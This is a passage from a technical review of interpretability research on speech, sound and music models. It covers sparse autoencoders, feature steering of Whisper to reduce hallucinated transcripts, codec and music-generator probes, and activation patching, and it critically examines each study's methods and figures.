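The first entry changes with all three properties and the second with two, so neither has a single meaning. The properties can still be recovered if they rarely occur together. For a nasal frame, the dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves (0, 1, 0), which identifies the frame as nasal. But if all three properties occur at once with equal strength, their directions add up to zero and the properties can't be recovered from the vector.

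A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn such directions from unlabelled vectors. Given a layer's vector $h$, it computes a longer list of features $f$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets most of the features to zero. Older versions set negative values to zero and add a penalty for large activations to the training loss:

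$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The Top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. With $k = 2$, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). Batch-Top-k applies the limit to many frames together, so a complex frame can have more active features than a simple one.

This training does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that a short description of each vector will use the properties that vary separately in the sound.

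Reid trained a sparse autoencoder on the small Whisper model and found that many of its features responded to particular speech sounds. Sadov also trained one, with only 200 features, and most of the features Sadov examined responded to several similar sounds. One responded to *th*, and reducing its activation removed *th* from several places in the transcript of one recording. *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) found that a small set of high-variance features in HuBERT's last layer corresponded to phonetic events.

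### AudioSAE and the stability of its features

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper-small and HuBERT Base. Each SAE has 6,144 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer, and uses Batch-Top-k with an average of 50 active features per frame. They trained the SAEs on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

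If features reflect the structure of a speech model, an SAE trained from different random weights should find them again. Aparin and colleagues compared when features are active. For features $a$ and $b$, they divided the number of frames in which both are active by the number in which at least one is:

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A feature counts as found again if $\chi$ exceeds 0.5 for some feature of the other SAE. For example, two features that are each active in 100 frames must share at least 67 of them. According to the abstract, over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds. The table gives the percentage of all 6,144 features that were found again for HuBERT, the only model with a published comparison of seeds.

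| Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
| Sound events | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |
| Music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |

The headline figure therefore holds only for the later layers, and for sound events it doesn't hold in any layer. The percentages may be somewhat too low, because a feature that responds only to music can't be matched using audiobooks. But in layer 1, fewer than 8% of features reappeared on any kind of recording. An individual feature from an early layer may therefore reflect one training run of the SAE more than it reflects HuBERT.

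HuBERT and Whisper shared hardly any features, at most 180 of 6,144 on audiobooks. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training data and objectives.

### Finding and erasing accents, gender and vowels

Aparin and colleagues ranked features by how well each separates the classes in each classification task. They then rebuilt the layer's vectors from only the top features, or from all the others, and trained a classifier on the rebuilt vectors. About 10 to 150 features were enough to capture most of the information about whether the speaker was a man or a woman, or whether the speech was noisy. For five accents or five emotions, it took 500 to 3,000 features. The accent scores may be too high if the same speakers occur in the training and test recordings.

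Erasing a property took many more features than detecting it, and erasing an accent took around 2,000. These results are compatible because an accent affects many vowels, consonants and pitch patterns, and a classifier can detect it from only some of them.

HuBERT's last layer spreads information about the vowel A across many features. Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the names of letters and removed features from that layer, starting with those that best identified the letter A. After each removal they retrained a classifier. They had to remove 1,152 features, 19% of the total, to erase A almost completely. Recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly stable until they had removed more than 27%, so the features are selective to some degree.

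The number of features that must be removed depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without the penalty because it can use any remaining trace of the vowel, but they acknowledge that it trained poorly because there were more features than training examples. With either classifier, the number is far above the handful one might expect if each feature had one meaning.

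### Phone labels, laughter and whispering

Aparin and colleagues also labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was being spoken in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On new recordings, they report accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper's last layer and 0.89 for HuBERT's.

These figures are not comparable to a probe's accuracy, because a frame counts as correct if any active feature has the right label. If a frame had 20 active features with labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, it would be correct about 40% of the time, or 73% with 50 features. The real labels are much better than random ones, since each has to be right in most of the frames used to assign it, but wrong labels don't lower the score. A fairer test would predict a single phoneme for each frame by a vote among the active features.

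Other features correspond to ways of using the voice. Aparin and colleagues searched for individual features that separate recordings with a given label from all others, and accepted any with an F1 above 0.5 at some threshold. They found features for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Both models also had features for sighing and sneezing, and HuBERT had features for whispering in layers 1 to 5. The researchers found no reliable features for breathing or animal sounds.

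The one whispering feature with a published score, in layer 4, has an F1 of 0.6, which means it would miss four in ten whispers if its misses and false alarms were equally common. The score may be optimistic, because the search picks the best of thousands of features and the best threshold for each. Still, the feature partly tracks whispering, even though the SAE was trained without labels. Two features in layer 11 of HuBERT mark the beginning and end of speech. They were found by averaging the spectrograms of the frames that activate each feature.

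Aparin and colleagues also compared features with the brain activity of 19 people listening to an audiobook. After correction for multiple tests, about 1.5% of 1,000 HuBERT features and 1% of 1,000 Whisper features correlated with the signal from one electrode. Many of these features responded to particular vowels. This is only weak evidence that the features resemble anything in the brain, because any signal that varies with the vowels might correlate with a listener's response to them.

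### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain no speech. It also calculates a probability that a recording has no speech, and Aparin and colleagues count a false detection if this is below 0.5 for a non-speech clip. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features of non-speech clips and selected the 100 features with the largest weights $\beta_j$. They then changed those features and passed the rebuilt vector on to the rest of Whisper:

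$$\tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}(f + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad s_j = -\operatorname{sign}(\beta_j)$$

For all other features, $s_j$ is 0. The next table gives the rate of false detections on three collections of non-speech audio and the percentage of words that Whisper got wrong on clean speech. The plain vector is the average difference between clips with and without false detections, computed without an SAE.

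| Change to Whisper | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | Word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.2 |
| Plain vector | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
| 100 features, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| 100 features, $\alpha = 3$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.4 |

Aparin and colleagues report that with $\alpha = 1$ the average falls from 0.37 to 0.11, while word errors rise by 0.4 points. About a quarter of the fall comes from inserting the SAE, since rebuilding the vectors without changing any feature already lowers the average to 0.30, mostly because of WHAM. Aparin and colleagues say that this effect needs further study. It may occur because the SAE fails to rebuild some of the detail that Whisper mistakes for speech.

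Tripling the steering strength almost eliminates false detections but also destroys speech recognition. A low rate of false detections therefore counts as evidence that steering worked only if Whisper can still transcribe speech. The damage depends on how many features are changed. With only ten features and $\alpha = 3$, the word error rate stayed at 5.4%, and the average rate of false detections was 0.19.

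A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), kept the training and test clips strictly apart. It also used a broader definition of hallucination, which counts a clip if either the no-speech probability is too low or Whisper is too confident in its text. Steering features cut the hallucination rate from 72.6% to 14.1% in Whisper-small, and from 86.9% to 27.3% in the much larger Whisper large-v3. The method thus reduces hallucinations on new recordings and in a second model.

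### Accent, age and gender in codecs

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a codec's accent information sparse features retain. They averaged each recording's vectors, trained Top-k sparse autoencoders on the averages, and used a linear classifier to tell North American from British accents. They also tested two reduced versions of the features, one showing only which features were active and the other containing only the sorted activation strengths.

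The table shows the macro-F1 of a linear classifier on the original vectors, and the change in points when the classifier uses sparse features instead. These SAEs have ten times as many features as the codec has dimensions, and the number of active features is 5% of the number of dimensions.

| Codec | Original vectors | All feature values | Which are active | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
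| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

SpeechTokenizer and Mimi are trained partly to imitate a self-supervised speech model, while EnCodec and DAC are not. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, knowing which features are active is almost as useful for identifying accents as knowing their values, as one would expect if particular features corresponded to particular pronunciations. In DAC, a sorted list of feature strengths works better than knowing which features are active. That is a strange way to encode an accent, because the list omits which feature each strength belongs to. The recordings come from 11 datasets, so differences in recording conditions could explain part of this result.

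Wang and colleagues treat a small loss as a sign that a codec is more interpretable. EnCodec does badly by that measure, but its vectors have only 128 dimensions, so the 5% rule leaves it seven active features, compared with 52 for DAC. They acknowledge that this difference may affect the comparison.

A second 2026 study by Wang, Feng and colleagues, with the same main title, changed features and decoded the result into sound. For each pair of groups, such as men and women, it selected the 30 features that were active more often in one group and the 30 that were active more often in the other. Whenever one of these features was active, the study replaced its value with $-\alpha$ if it was one of the original group's features and $+\alpha$ if it was one of the target group's. The study then evaluated the new recordings with separate classifiers.

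Gender was the easiest to change. In all five codecs, recordings of women came to be classified as male, and in three of them recordings of men were classified as almost certainly female at the highest strength. Older speakers came to sound younger in every codec, but making young adults sound older worked less consistently and failed in EnCodec. Changes of accent also varied with the codec and the direction. Many of the shifts were already large at $\alpha = 0$, which only deletes the selected features.

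The edits also generally increased word errors and lowered predicted sound quality, so the features encode more than the intended trait. Editing random features in Mimi produced smaller shifts, which suggests that the selection matters. However, the random set may include rarely active features, which the selection excludes. An edit does nothing in frames where a feature is inactive, so this difference could partly explain the smaller shifts. Random features that are as active as the selected ones would be a more convincing control.

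*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (Du et al., 2026) compares emotional and neutral synthetic speech with the same text and speaker, so differences in text or speaker can't explain why a feature is more active in one version. Outside speech, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek et al., 2025) relates sparse features to pitch, loudness and timbre.

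### Naming features automatically

Nobody can listen to examples for thousands of features in every layer. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, automated the naming for the audio language model Qwen2-Audio. They trained SAEs on three layers of its language model, with up to 250 active features per token. For each feature $j$ and each recording of $T$ tokens, they calculated

$$r_j = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_{t,j}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[f_{t,j} > 0]\right)$$

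which is the feature's average activation multiplied by the share of tokens in which it is active. This favours recordings that activate the feature throughout over those with one brief peak. A second audio language model describes the four recordings with the highest scores, and a text model summarises what the descriptions have in common.

The names matched the sound labels of the FSD50K dataset with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.08 when the same procedure named the model's original dimensions. Choosing recordings by average activation alone gave an F1 of 0.42. Experts who listened to the recordings for 50 concepts rated the names 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the names of the original dimensions.

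These scores apply to a favourable selection of features. Before naming any features, Faisal and colleagues kept the 5,000 whose top recordings were most alike according to CLAP, a network that places matching sounds and captions close together. They then used CLAP to decide whether a name matched a label. The expert ratings avoid this circularity, but the experts also heard only the recordings that best represented each feature. Reid's neurons likewise seemed to have a single meaning when judged by their strongest examples, but weaker examples contradicted this.

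Automatic feature names also depend on the model that describes the recordings. Aparin and colleagues built a similar system for HuBERT and Whisper, and it produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping" that weren't among the datasets' labels. But it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". A captioning model trained mostly on music and sounds won't name phones, even if a feature tracks them precisely.

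### Sparse features and linear probes

Like a deeper layer, an SAE can make information easier to extract but can't add any, and its features rarely improve prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (Mariotte, Lebourdais et al., 2025) tested this on ten singing techniques with HuBERT, WavLM and two other models. Linear probes did about as well on sparse features as on the original vectors, except when very few features were active. The sparse features were also no better for predicting measurements such as pitch, loudness and formants.

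Completeness did improve. This score is higher when fewer dimensions are needed to predict a measurement. Mariotte and colleagues expected the improvement, because the same information has to fit into fewer active features. Higher completeness makes a feature easier to inspect than a probe's weighted sum of 768 entries, but it doesn't guarantee that the feature has a single meaning.

In AudioSAE's vowel tests, one or two sparse features were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy, but so were one or two of HuBERT's original dimensions. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026) reports that in a CLAP-type encoder, the evidence for a label is concentrated in about eight sparse features on average, while in speech encoders it is spread over larger sets with more mixed meanings. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.12 between how well sparse networks predict the next layer and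 how often their features have one meaning. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found meaningful features.

An SAE is more useful than a probe when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs labels, and no one would have trained one to detect the beginning and end of speech without first suspecting that HuBERT marks them. Once an SAE has turned up a candidate property, a probe with proper controls usually better measures how much information about it a layer contains.

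Steering is the strongest practical argument for SAEs, since both Whisper studies found that changing SAE features worked better than adding a plain vector. But the methods differ in more than sparsity, because a trained classifier chooses the features, while the plain vector is a difference between averages. The changes may also differ in size. Steering along the weights of a linear probe trained on Whisper's original vectors, with changes of the same size, would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE.

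## Sound events, musical pitch and timbre

Aparin and colleagues found features for laughter and environmental noise in HuBERT and Whisper, which were trained mainly on speech. Other networks are trained on barks, sirens and songs, or on music alone. These networks differ from speech models mostly in their training tasks.

| Kind of model | Examples | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tagger | VGGish, Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) | Name the sounds in a clip |
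| Self-supervised audio model | BEATs, MuQ, MusicFM | Predict hidden parts of a recording |
| Codec autoencoder | EnCodec, WavTokenizer | Rebuild the sound from a compressed version |
| Music generator | Jukebox, MusicGen, DiffRhythm | Predict the next codec token, or turn noise into music step by step |

The models also differ in their inputs. AST splits a mel spectrogram into patches, so each of its vectors covers a band of frequencies as well as a stretch of time. Jukebox and MusicGen take codec tokens, while DiffRhythm uses a codec's continuous vectors.

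Music also offers a cleaner test of pitch than speech, where F0 glides constantly and depends on the speaker. A piano note holds its pitch, and pitches in Western music come in fixed steps called semitones, each about 6% higher in frequency than the last. Researchers can synthesise the same note on dozens of instruments, so they know its pitch exactly and can vary the timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a guitar) while keeping the pitch fixed.

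### Neurons in sound classifiers

Early work matched neurons to acoustic measurements. *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features* (2019) reports a VGGish neuron whose activation correlated with loudness at 0.76. This method requires choosing the measurement in advance. In *AND* (Audio Network Dissection), Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) used a captioning model and a text model to name neurons, much as Faisal and colleagues later named sparse features. They used clips from ESC-50, a collection of 50 classes of everyday sound. The method removed any point from a neuron's summary that also fitted the clips that activated the neuron least.

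The method can be checked on output neurons, because each one stands for a known class. A variant that picks a label from a fixed list labelled all 50 correctly in AST, 76% in a fully fine-tuned BEATs, and 58% in a BEATs where only the output layer had been trained on ESC-50. Neurons in the middle of a network are harder to check because nobody knows their correct labels. After a trial with crowdworkers went badly, Wu and colleagues rated the summaries for 120 of AST's neurons themselves and gave them an average of 3.5 out of 5.

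Removing all the neurons whose descriptions mentioned a given class, about 2,800 in AST, lowered the model's score for that class by 10.7 and its scores for other classes by 6.8. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both by 13.5. The labelled neurons are somewhat selective, but AST seems to depend on them less than on neurons chosen at random. In the BEATs model with only a new output layer, removing the labelled neurons had almost no selective effect, lowering the score for the given class by 0.65 and the scores for other classes by 0.55.

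In AST, the share of neurons without a common theme fell in deeper layers, while in the BEATs model that kept its self-supervised weights, it stayed level. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training gradually narrows what neurons respond to. However, they searched for themes in the same dataset that AST was trained to classify, so its deeper neurons should group those clips neatly. They might group sounds from other sources less neatly.

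### From notes to genres

In the master's thesis *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*, Gautam (2026) examines whether sound classifiers build up from simple to complex properties, as human hearing is thought to. The thesis tests layers of AST and three convolutional networks (VGGish, CLAP and MobileNetV3) on three music tasks and three speech tasks. In the convolutional networks, note names were easiest to recover from early layers, while genre and the number of speakers needed deeper ones. Cutting every clip to one second left the trends in CLAP much the same, so differences in clip length don't explain those trends.

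AST fits the hierarchy less well. Identifying note names again worked best from the earliest layers, but speaker counting, one of the most abstract tasks, worked about equally well from every layer. A simpler explanation for the note result is that a classifier rarely needs note names, since a trumpet gets the same label whatever note it plays. That would also explain why music generators, which have to continue a melody, encode pitch more clearly in their deeper layers.

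Gautam's second experiment tests whether a model uses information about instruments, as well as whether it encodes it. An AST trained only to classify genres also encoded instruments, most clearly in its middle layers. Adding a guitar vector to its activations raised the probability of rock or metal, and subtracting the vector lowered it. A piano vector had no strong effect on classical, jazz or rock, as expected for an instrument common to many genres.

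Adding the guitar vector did almost nothing in early layers, where it most resembled the vector for rock and metal. This is good evidence that its effect doesn't come only from that resemblance and that the classifier uses something related to guitars. The vector may also include other properties of guitar recordings, such as a bright spectrum.

### Notes, chords and tempo in music generators

In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic test set called SynTheory. Each part varies one musical property while holding others fixed. The note set, for example, covers 12 pitch classes (C, C sharp and so on, regardless of octave), nine octaves and 92 instruments. Wei and colleagues averaged each model's vectors over four seconds, trained probes on the averages and chose the best layer for each task.

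The table compares the generators with hand-designed features. Chroma measures the energy in each pitch class, summed over octaves. The last row combines chroma with a mel spectrogram and cepstral coefficients. Scores are accuracies, except for tempo, where they are $R^2$.

| Input to the probe | Note | Chord type | Chord progression | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
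| MusicGen Small | 0.897 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| MusicGen Large | 0.866 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.965 |
| MusicGen's codec | 0.729 | 0.879 | 0.330 | 0.947 |
| Chroma | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.869 | 0.847 |
| All hand-designed features | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.868 | 0.947 |

The generators encode all these properties, but the results for notes and chord types are weak evidence of what they learned, because chroma features do better than MusicGen on both without any training. Tempo is a stricter test, because the probes were trained on medium tempos and had to extrapolate to slower and faster ones. But the recordings were metronome-like clicks, and the hand-designed features did almost as well.

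Chord progressions are more revealing. Six of the ten major-key progressions in the test consist of the same four chords in different orders, and averaging over time discards order. This probably explains most of the codec's low score. In MusicGen's transformer, attention carries earlier chords into later vectors, so the average can still reflect which chord came first. (The hand-designed features included measures of change over time, which the codec's average did not.)

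MusicGen Small scored higher than MusicGen Large on every task in the table except chord type, where they were nearly equal. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model encodes music theory more efficiently. But they used the same probe settings for all the generators, and settings that suit the small model's 1,024 dimensions may suit the large model's 2,048 less well.

### Pitch height and pitch class

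The A above middle C has a frequency of 440 Hz, and the A below it has a frequency of 220 Hz. They differ in pitch height but share a pitch class. Psychologists often picture pitch as a helix, with height along the axis and one turn per octave, so that all the A's line up vertically.

A model that encodes only pitch height should place two A's an octave apart further from each other than A is from the neighbouring B, while a model that encodes only pitch class should give the two A's nearly identical vectors. *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music* (Grasse and Tata, 2026) compared these predictions with the distances between models' vectors for notes from 30 instruments. wav2vec 2.0, data2vec, Whisper, AST and the music model MERT all encoded height, and none showed octave equivalence.

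They then trained wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec further on 460 hours each of unlabelled speech and music. Octave equivalence still didn't appear, but it did when the models learned to transcribe piano recordings, even though the targets were 88 separate keys with no pitch-class labels. Training on speech recognition did not produce it, so labelled training alone was not responsible.

Like an ABX test, this test measures how prominent pitch class is, so a probe might still have found it in the models that failed. The transcription result is also limited to two models and one instrument, the piano. Piano music has many simultaneous notes over a wide range, and Grasse and Tata point out that simpler melodies might not have been enough.

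Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for the helix itself in Jukebox and MusicGen. They averaged each model's vectors for 36 consecutive notes and reduced them to five main directions. Then they took every set of three directions and fitted

$$y(p) = h(p)\,c + r(p)\,[\cos\theta(p)\,u + \sin\theta(p)\,v]$$

where $p$ is the note's position in semitones, $c$ is the axis of the helix, and $u$ and $v$ span the plane of rotation. Height $h$, radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ all change steadily with $p$. The score, called helicality, is the inverse of the mean squared error, so a closer fit scores higher.

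In Jukebox, the best layer's score ranged from 0.81 for an ocarina to 9.41 for a Hammond organ. Yagi and colleagues conclude that both generators embed pitch in a helix, because every instrument scored above 0.37, the score for random points. This threshold is too low, because a pure tone, which has no harmonics, scored 0.62 even though they describe pure tones as not forming a helix. A high score also doesn't guarantee octave equivalence, because the fit allowed more than one turn per octave. The helix for a clean electric guitar turned twice per octave, which puts notes half an octave apart at the same angle.

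With artificial tones, harmonics at two, four and eight times the fundamental made the helix clearer, while most other harmonics blurred it. This may be because those harmonics give tones an octave apart some frequencies in common. A tone with components at 220, 440, 880 and 1,760 Hz shares three of them with the tone an octave higher and none with the tone a semitone higher, whereas pure tones an octave apart share no components.

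The helix may therefore come largely from the sound. *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch* (2019) obtained a helix without a neural network by placing frequency bands close together if their loudness rose and fell together across recorded notes. Yagi and colleagues do not establish whether the helix in the generators arises in the transformer or before it. Running the same fit on the codec's vectors would help settle this.

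Some evidence suggests that music generators encode pitch height and pitch class along different directions, at least for instruments rich in octave harmonics. None of these studies removed one and checked whether the other remained, as Liu and colleagues did with speakers and phones.

### Rings of chords and keys

Chords provide another test of pitch class. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) trained three sparse autoencoders together on the music models MuQ and MusicFM. Each autoencoder received the same songs one semitone higher than the one before, and all three had to use the same feature numbers at each moment. If feature 7 responds to a C major chord in one autoencoder, it should then respond to C sharp major in the next. Lin and Xia looked in the first autoencoder for the feature whose direction was most similar to that of feature 7 in the next, say feature 52,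 and recorded it as the successor of feature 7. Repeating this step traces a path through the features.

Some paths closed into rings after exactly 12 steps. One ring contained the 12 major chords and another the 12 minor chords, both in order. Training never shifted a song by more than two semitones from its original pitch, so nothing forced the paths to close at an octave. A longer path did not close and followed the melody, much as we would expect if its features represented pitch height.

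A few labelled examples are enough to name every feature in a ring. On 810 Chinese pop songs with known chord boundaries, the most active feature in MuQ's rings gave the right chord 79.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a probe trained on labels.

MuQ also had a ring related to key. Each feature in the ring was active mainly during the chord on the fourth note of one key's scale, such as E flat in B flat major. Probes trained on labelled data could also detect the chords on the first and fifth notes, though less well, but the sparse autoencoder had no features for them. Lin and Xia argue that the probes assemble this information from separate chord features. They show that a fixed formula applied to the chord rings identifies the key of 59% to 64% of songs in three collections, close to the 64% to 66% achieved by a specialised program.

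In this musical example, one property can be inferred from another, which supports the warning about probes. The missing features are weaker evidence because each autoencoder could use only 48 features at a time and may have left out a faint signal that MuQ does encode. MusicFM had the chord rings but no key ring, so the key ring isn't a general property of music models.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre in codecs

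In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek and colleagues studied the compressed vectors that audio generators produce. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the continuous autoencoder used by Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm, with 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano as the audio. They then used linear probes to predict three properties, including timbre, from the sparse features. The timbre probe predicted the spectrum's centre of gravity, which measures only how bright a sound is.

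| Property | Number of classes | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 0.17–0.49 |
| Timbre | 20 | 0.17–0.46 |

Pitch was the easiest to predict despite having the most classes. The method may partly explain the low loudness scores. Paek and colleagues rescaled the features in every vector to the same overall size, which removes any information about loudness that the size carried. Exact accuracy also counts a guess in the next brightness class as completely wrong. Without probes on the original vectors, it isn't clear what was gained or lost by using sparse features.

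Paek and colleagues also used each probe's weights as a control vector. They added the vector to EnCodec's features for a choral recording and decoded the result. The targeted property (pitch, loudness or brightness) moved towards the chosen class while the other two changed little, but they presented this as an illustration and gave no scores.

They next followed DiffRhythm as it turned noise into 95 seconds of music in 32 steps. At each step $t$, they averaged the probe's output over the whole segment to get a value $p_{t,k}$ for each class $k$, and measured progress as

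$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|p_{t,k} - p_{0,k}|}{|p_{T,k} - p_{0,k}|}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is the last step. Over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at about step 21, followed by timbre. Paek and colleagues say that loudness remained unresolved at the end, but the formula gives exactly 1 at the last step for every property. Loudness can only have kept changing until then.

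They interpret the order as a sign that the model sets pitch before refining texture and dynamics. The averages discard timing, so the result only covers which pitches occur in the segment, and the melody could settle later. The order might also reflect differences in probe quality. The pitch probe was by far the best, and a poor probe can give unstable readings of a property that has already settled.

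### Finding and steering musical concepts

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, searched for concepts without choosing them in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on five layers each of MusicGen Small and Large, and kept features that were active in 1% to 25% of clips. Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others responded to electronic beeps or to a single sustained note on any instrument.

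In total, 4,697 features passed the filter, but different autoencoders sometimes found the same concept, such as distorted rock, so the number of distinct concepts is smaller. Half of the features came from one autoencoder on an early layer of MusicGen Large, and only 170 came from MusicGen Small. In the large model, automatic labels fitted features from deeper layers better than those from earlier layers.

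To test whether the features affect the music, Singh and colleagues added one feature's direction at a time while MusicGen Large generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They then used CLAP to measure whether the music had become more similar to the clips that activate the feature most. The similarity increased for 268 of 1,071 features overall, and for 15% to 35% depending on the autoencoder. They present this as proof that some features can be steered, but it is weak evidence on its own, because even random changes to the music would increase the similarity for some features, and they don't report a comparison with random changes for these counts.

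The listening test includes a random-direction control. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three versions best matched the target: the original, one steered with the feature, or one steered equally strongly in a random direction. They chose the feature-steered version 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. The features came from the 50 that had worked best as measured by CLAP, so the test shows that the best features have audible effects but provides little evidence about a typical feature.

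Other researchers start from a concept they want to control. *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering* (2025) adds a genre vector to MusicGen's residual stream. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) controls properties from music theory by varying the strength of such vectors over time and combining several at once.

Interventions seem to work best in the intermediate layers of a network. Singh and colleagues steered three layers and had the least success with the latest one. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) describes earlier work on MusicGen that used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. In that work, the middle layers were the most effective for tempo and timbre.

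*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) applied patching to AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step, three generators that start from noise. It used pairs of prompts that differed in tempo, instrument, vocals, mood or genre, and found that a few cross-attention layers in each model controlled most of these concepts. The text prompt enters the audio network through cross-attention, so the experiment may have located only where an instruction such as "add drums" enters the model. Other layers could hold the information about how drums sound.

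## Interventions inside speech recognisers

Speech recognition suits intervention experiments because every recording has a known transcript, so researchers can count how often a change inside the network turns a wrong word into the right one. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues did this in *Beyond Transcription* (2025), later published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. They used Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, and repeated several tests on Qwen2-Audio.

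### Four methods and one mistake

In one example, a voice says "white lice" in a sentence where a listener would expect "white rice", and the recogniser writes "rice".

Activation patching replaces part of the computation on this recording with the same part from another one. A component $C$ might be one attention head or one feed-forward block. The researcher saves its activation $a_C^{\text{ref}}$ on a reference recording, runs the model on "white lice", and changes the component's activation $a_C$ to

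$$\tilde a_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the reference activation completely replaces the original. If the model now outputs "lice", the component influenced the error. Ablation instead removes the component's contribution by setting $\tilde a_C = 0$.

The logit lens leaves the computation alone. It takes the decoder's state $r^l$ after layer $l$, normalises it, and multiplies it by the matrix $E$ that normally turns the last layer's state into a score for every token:

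$$z^l = E\,\mathrm{LN}(r^l)$$

If "lice" had the higher score at layer 20 and "rice" at layer 28, the decoder would have switched somewhere in between.

The encoder lens skips the top of the encoder. It sends the vectors $h^l$ from encoder layer $l$ straight to the decoder, which writes a whole transcript from them:

$$\hat y^l = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{LN}(h^l))$$

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) described this procedure in *DecoderLens* and ran it on Whisper. Glazer and colleagues later presented it as a new method, modelled on one for image generators.

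### Context against sound

Glazer and colleagues used a text-to-speech program to generate 700 spoken sentences like the "lice" example. They patched components throughout both models with activations from white noise and counted how many contextual errors this corrected to the spoken word.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Corrected by patching | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
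| Corrected through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

They conclude that the encoder represents expectations about context that can override the sound, and they take this as direct evidence that semantic influence originates in the encoder. That would be surprising, since the usual view is that Whisper's encoder processes sound and its decoder processes language.

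The table doesn't support such a strong claim. An error seems to count as corrected if patching any one of many components works. Whisper's encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, not counting individual heads. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of turning "rice" into "lice", at least one of the 64 would succeed for 86% of the errors. The 85% result is therefore compatible with each component having a very small effect. A success rate for each component would be much more informative.

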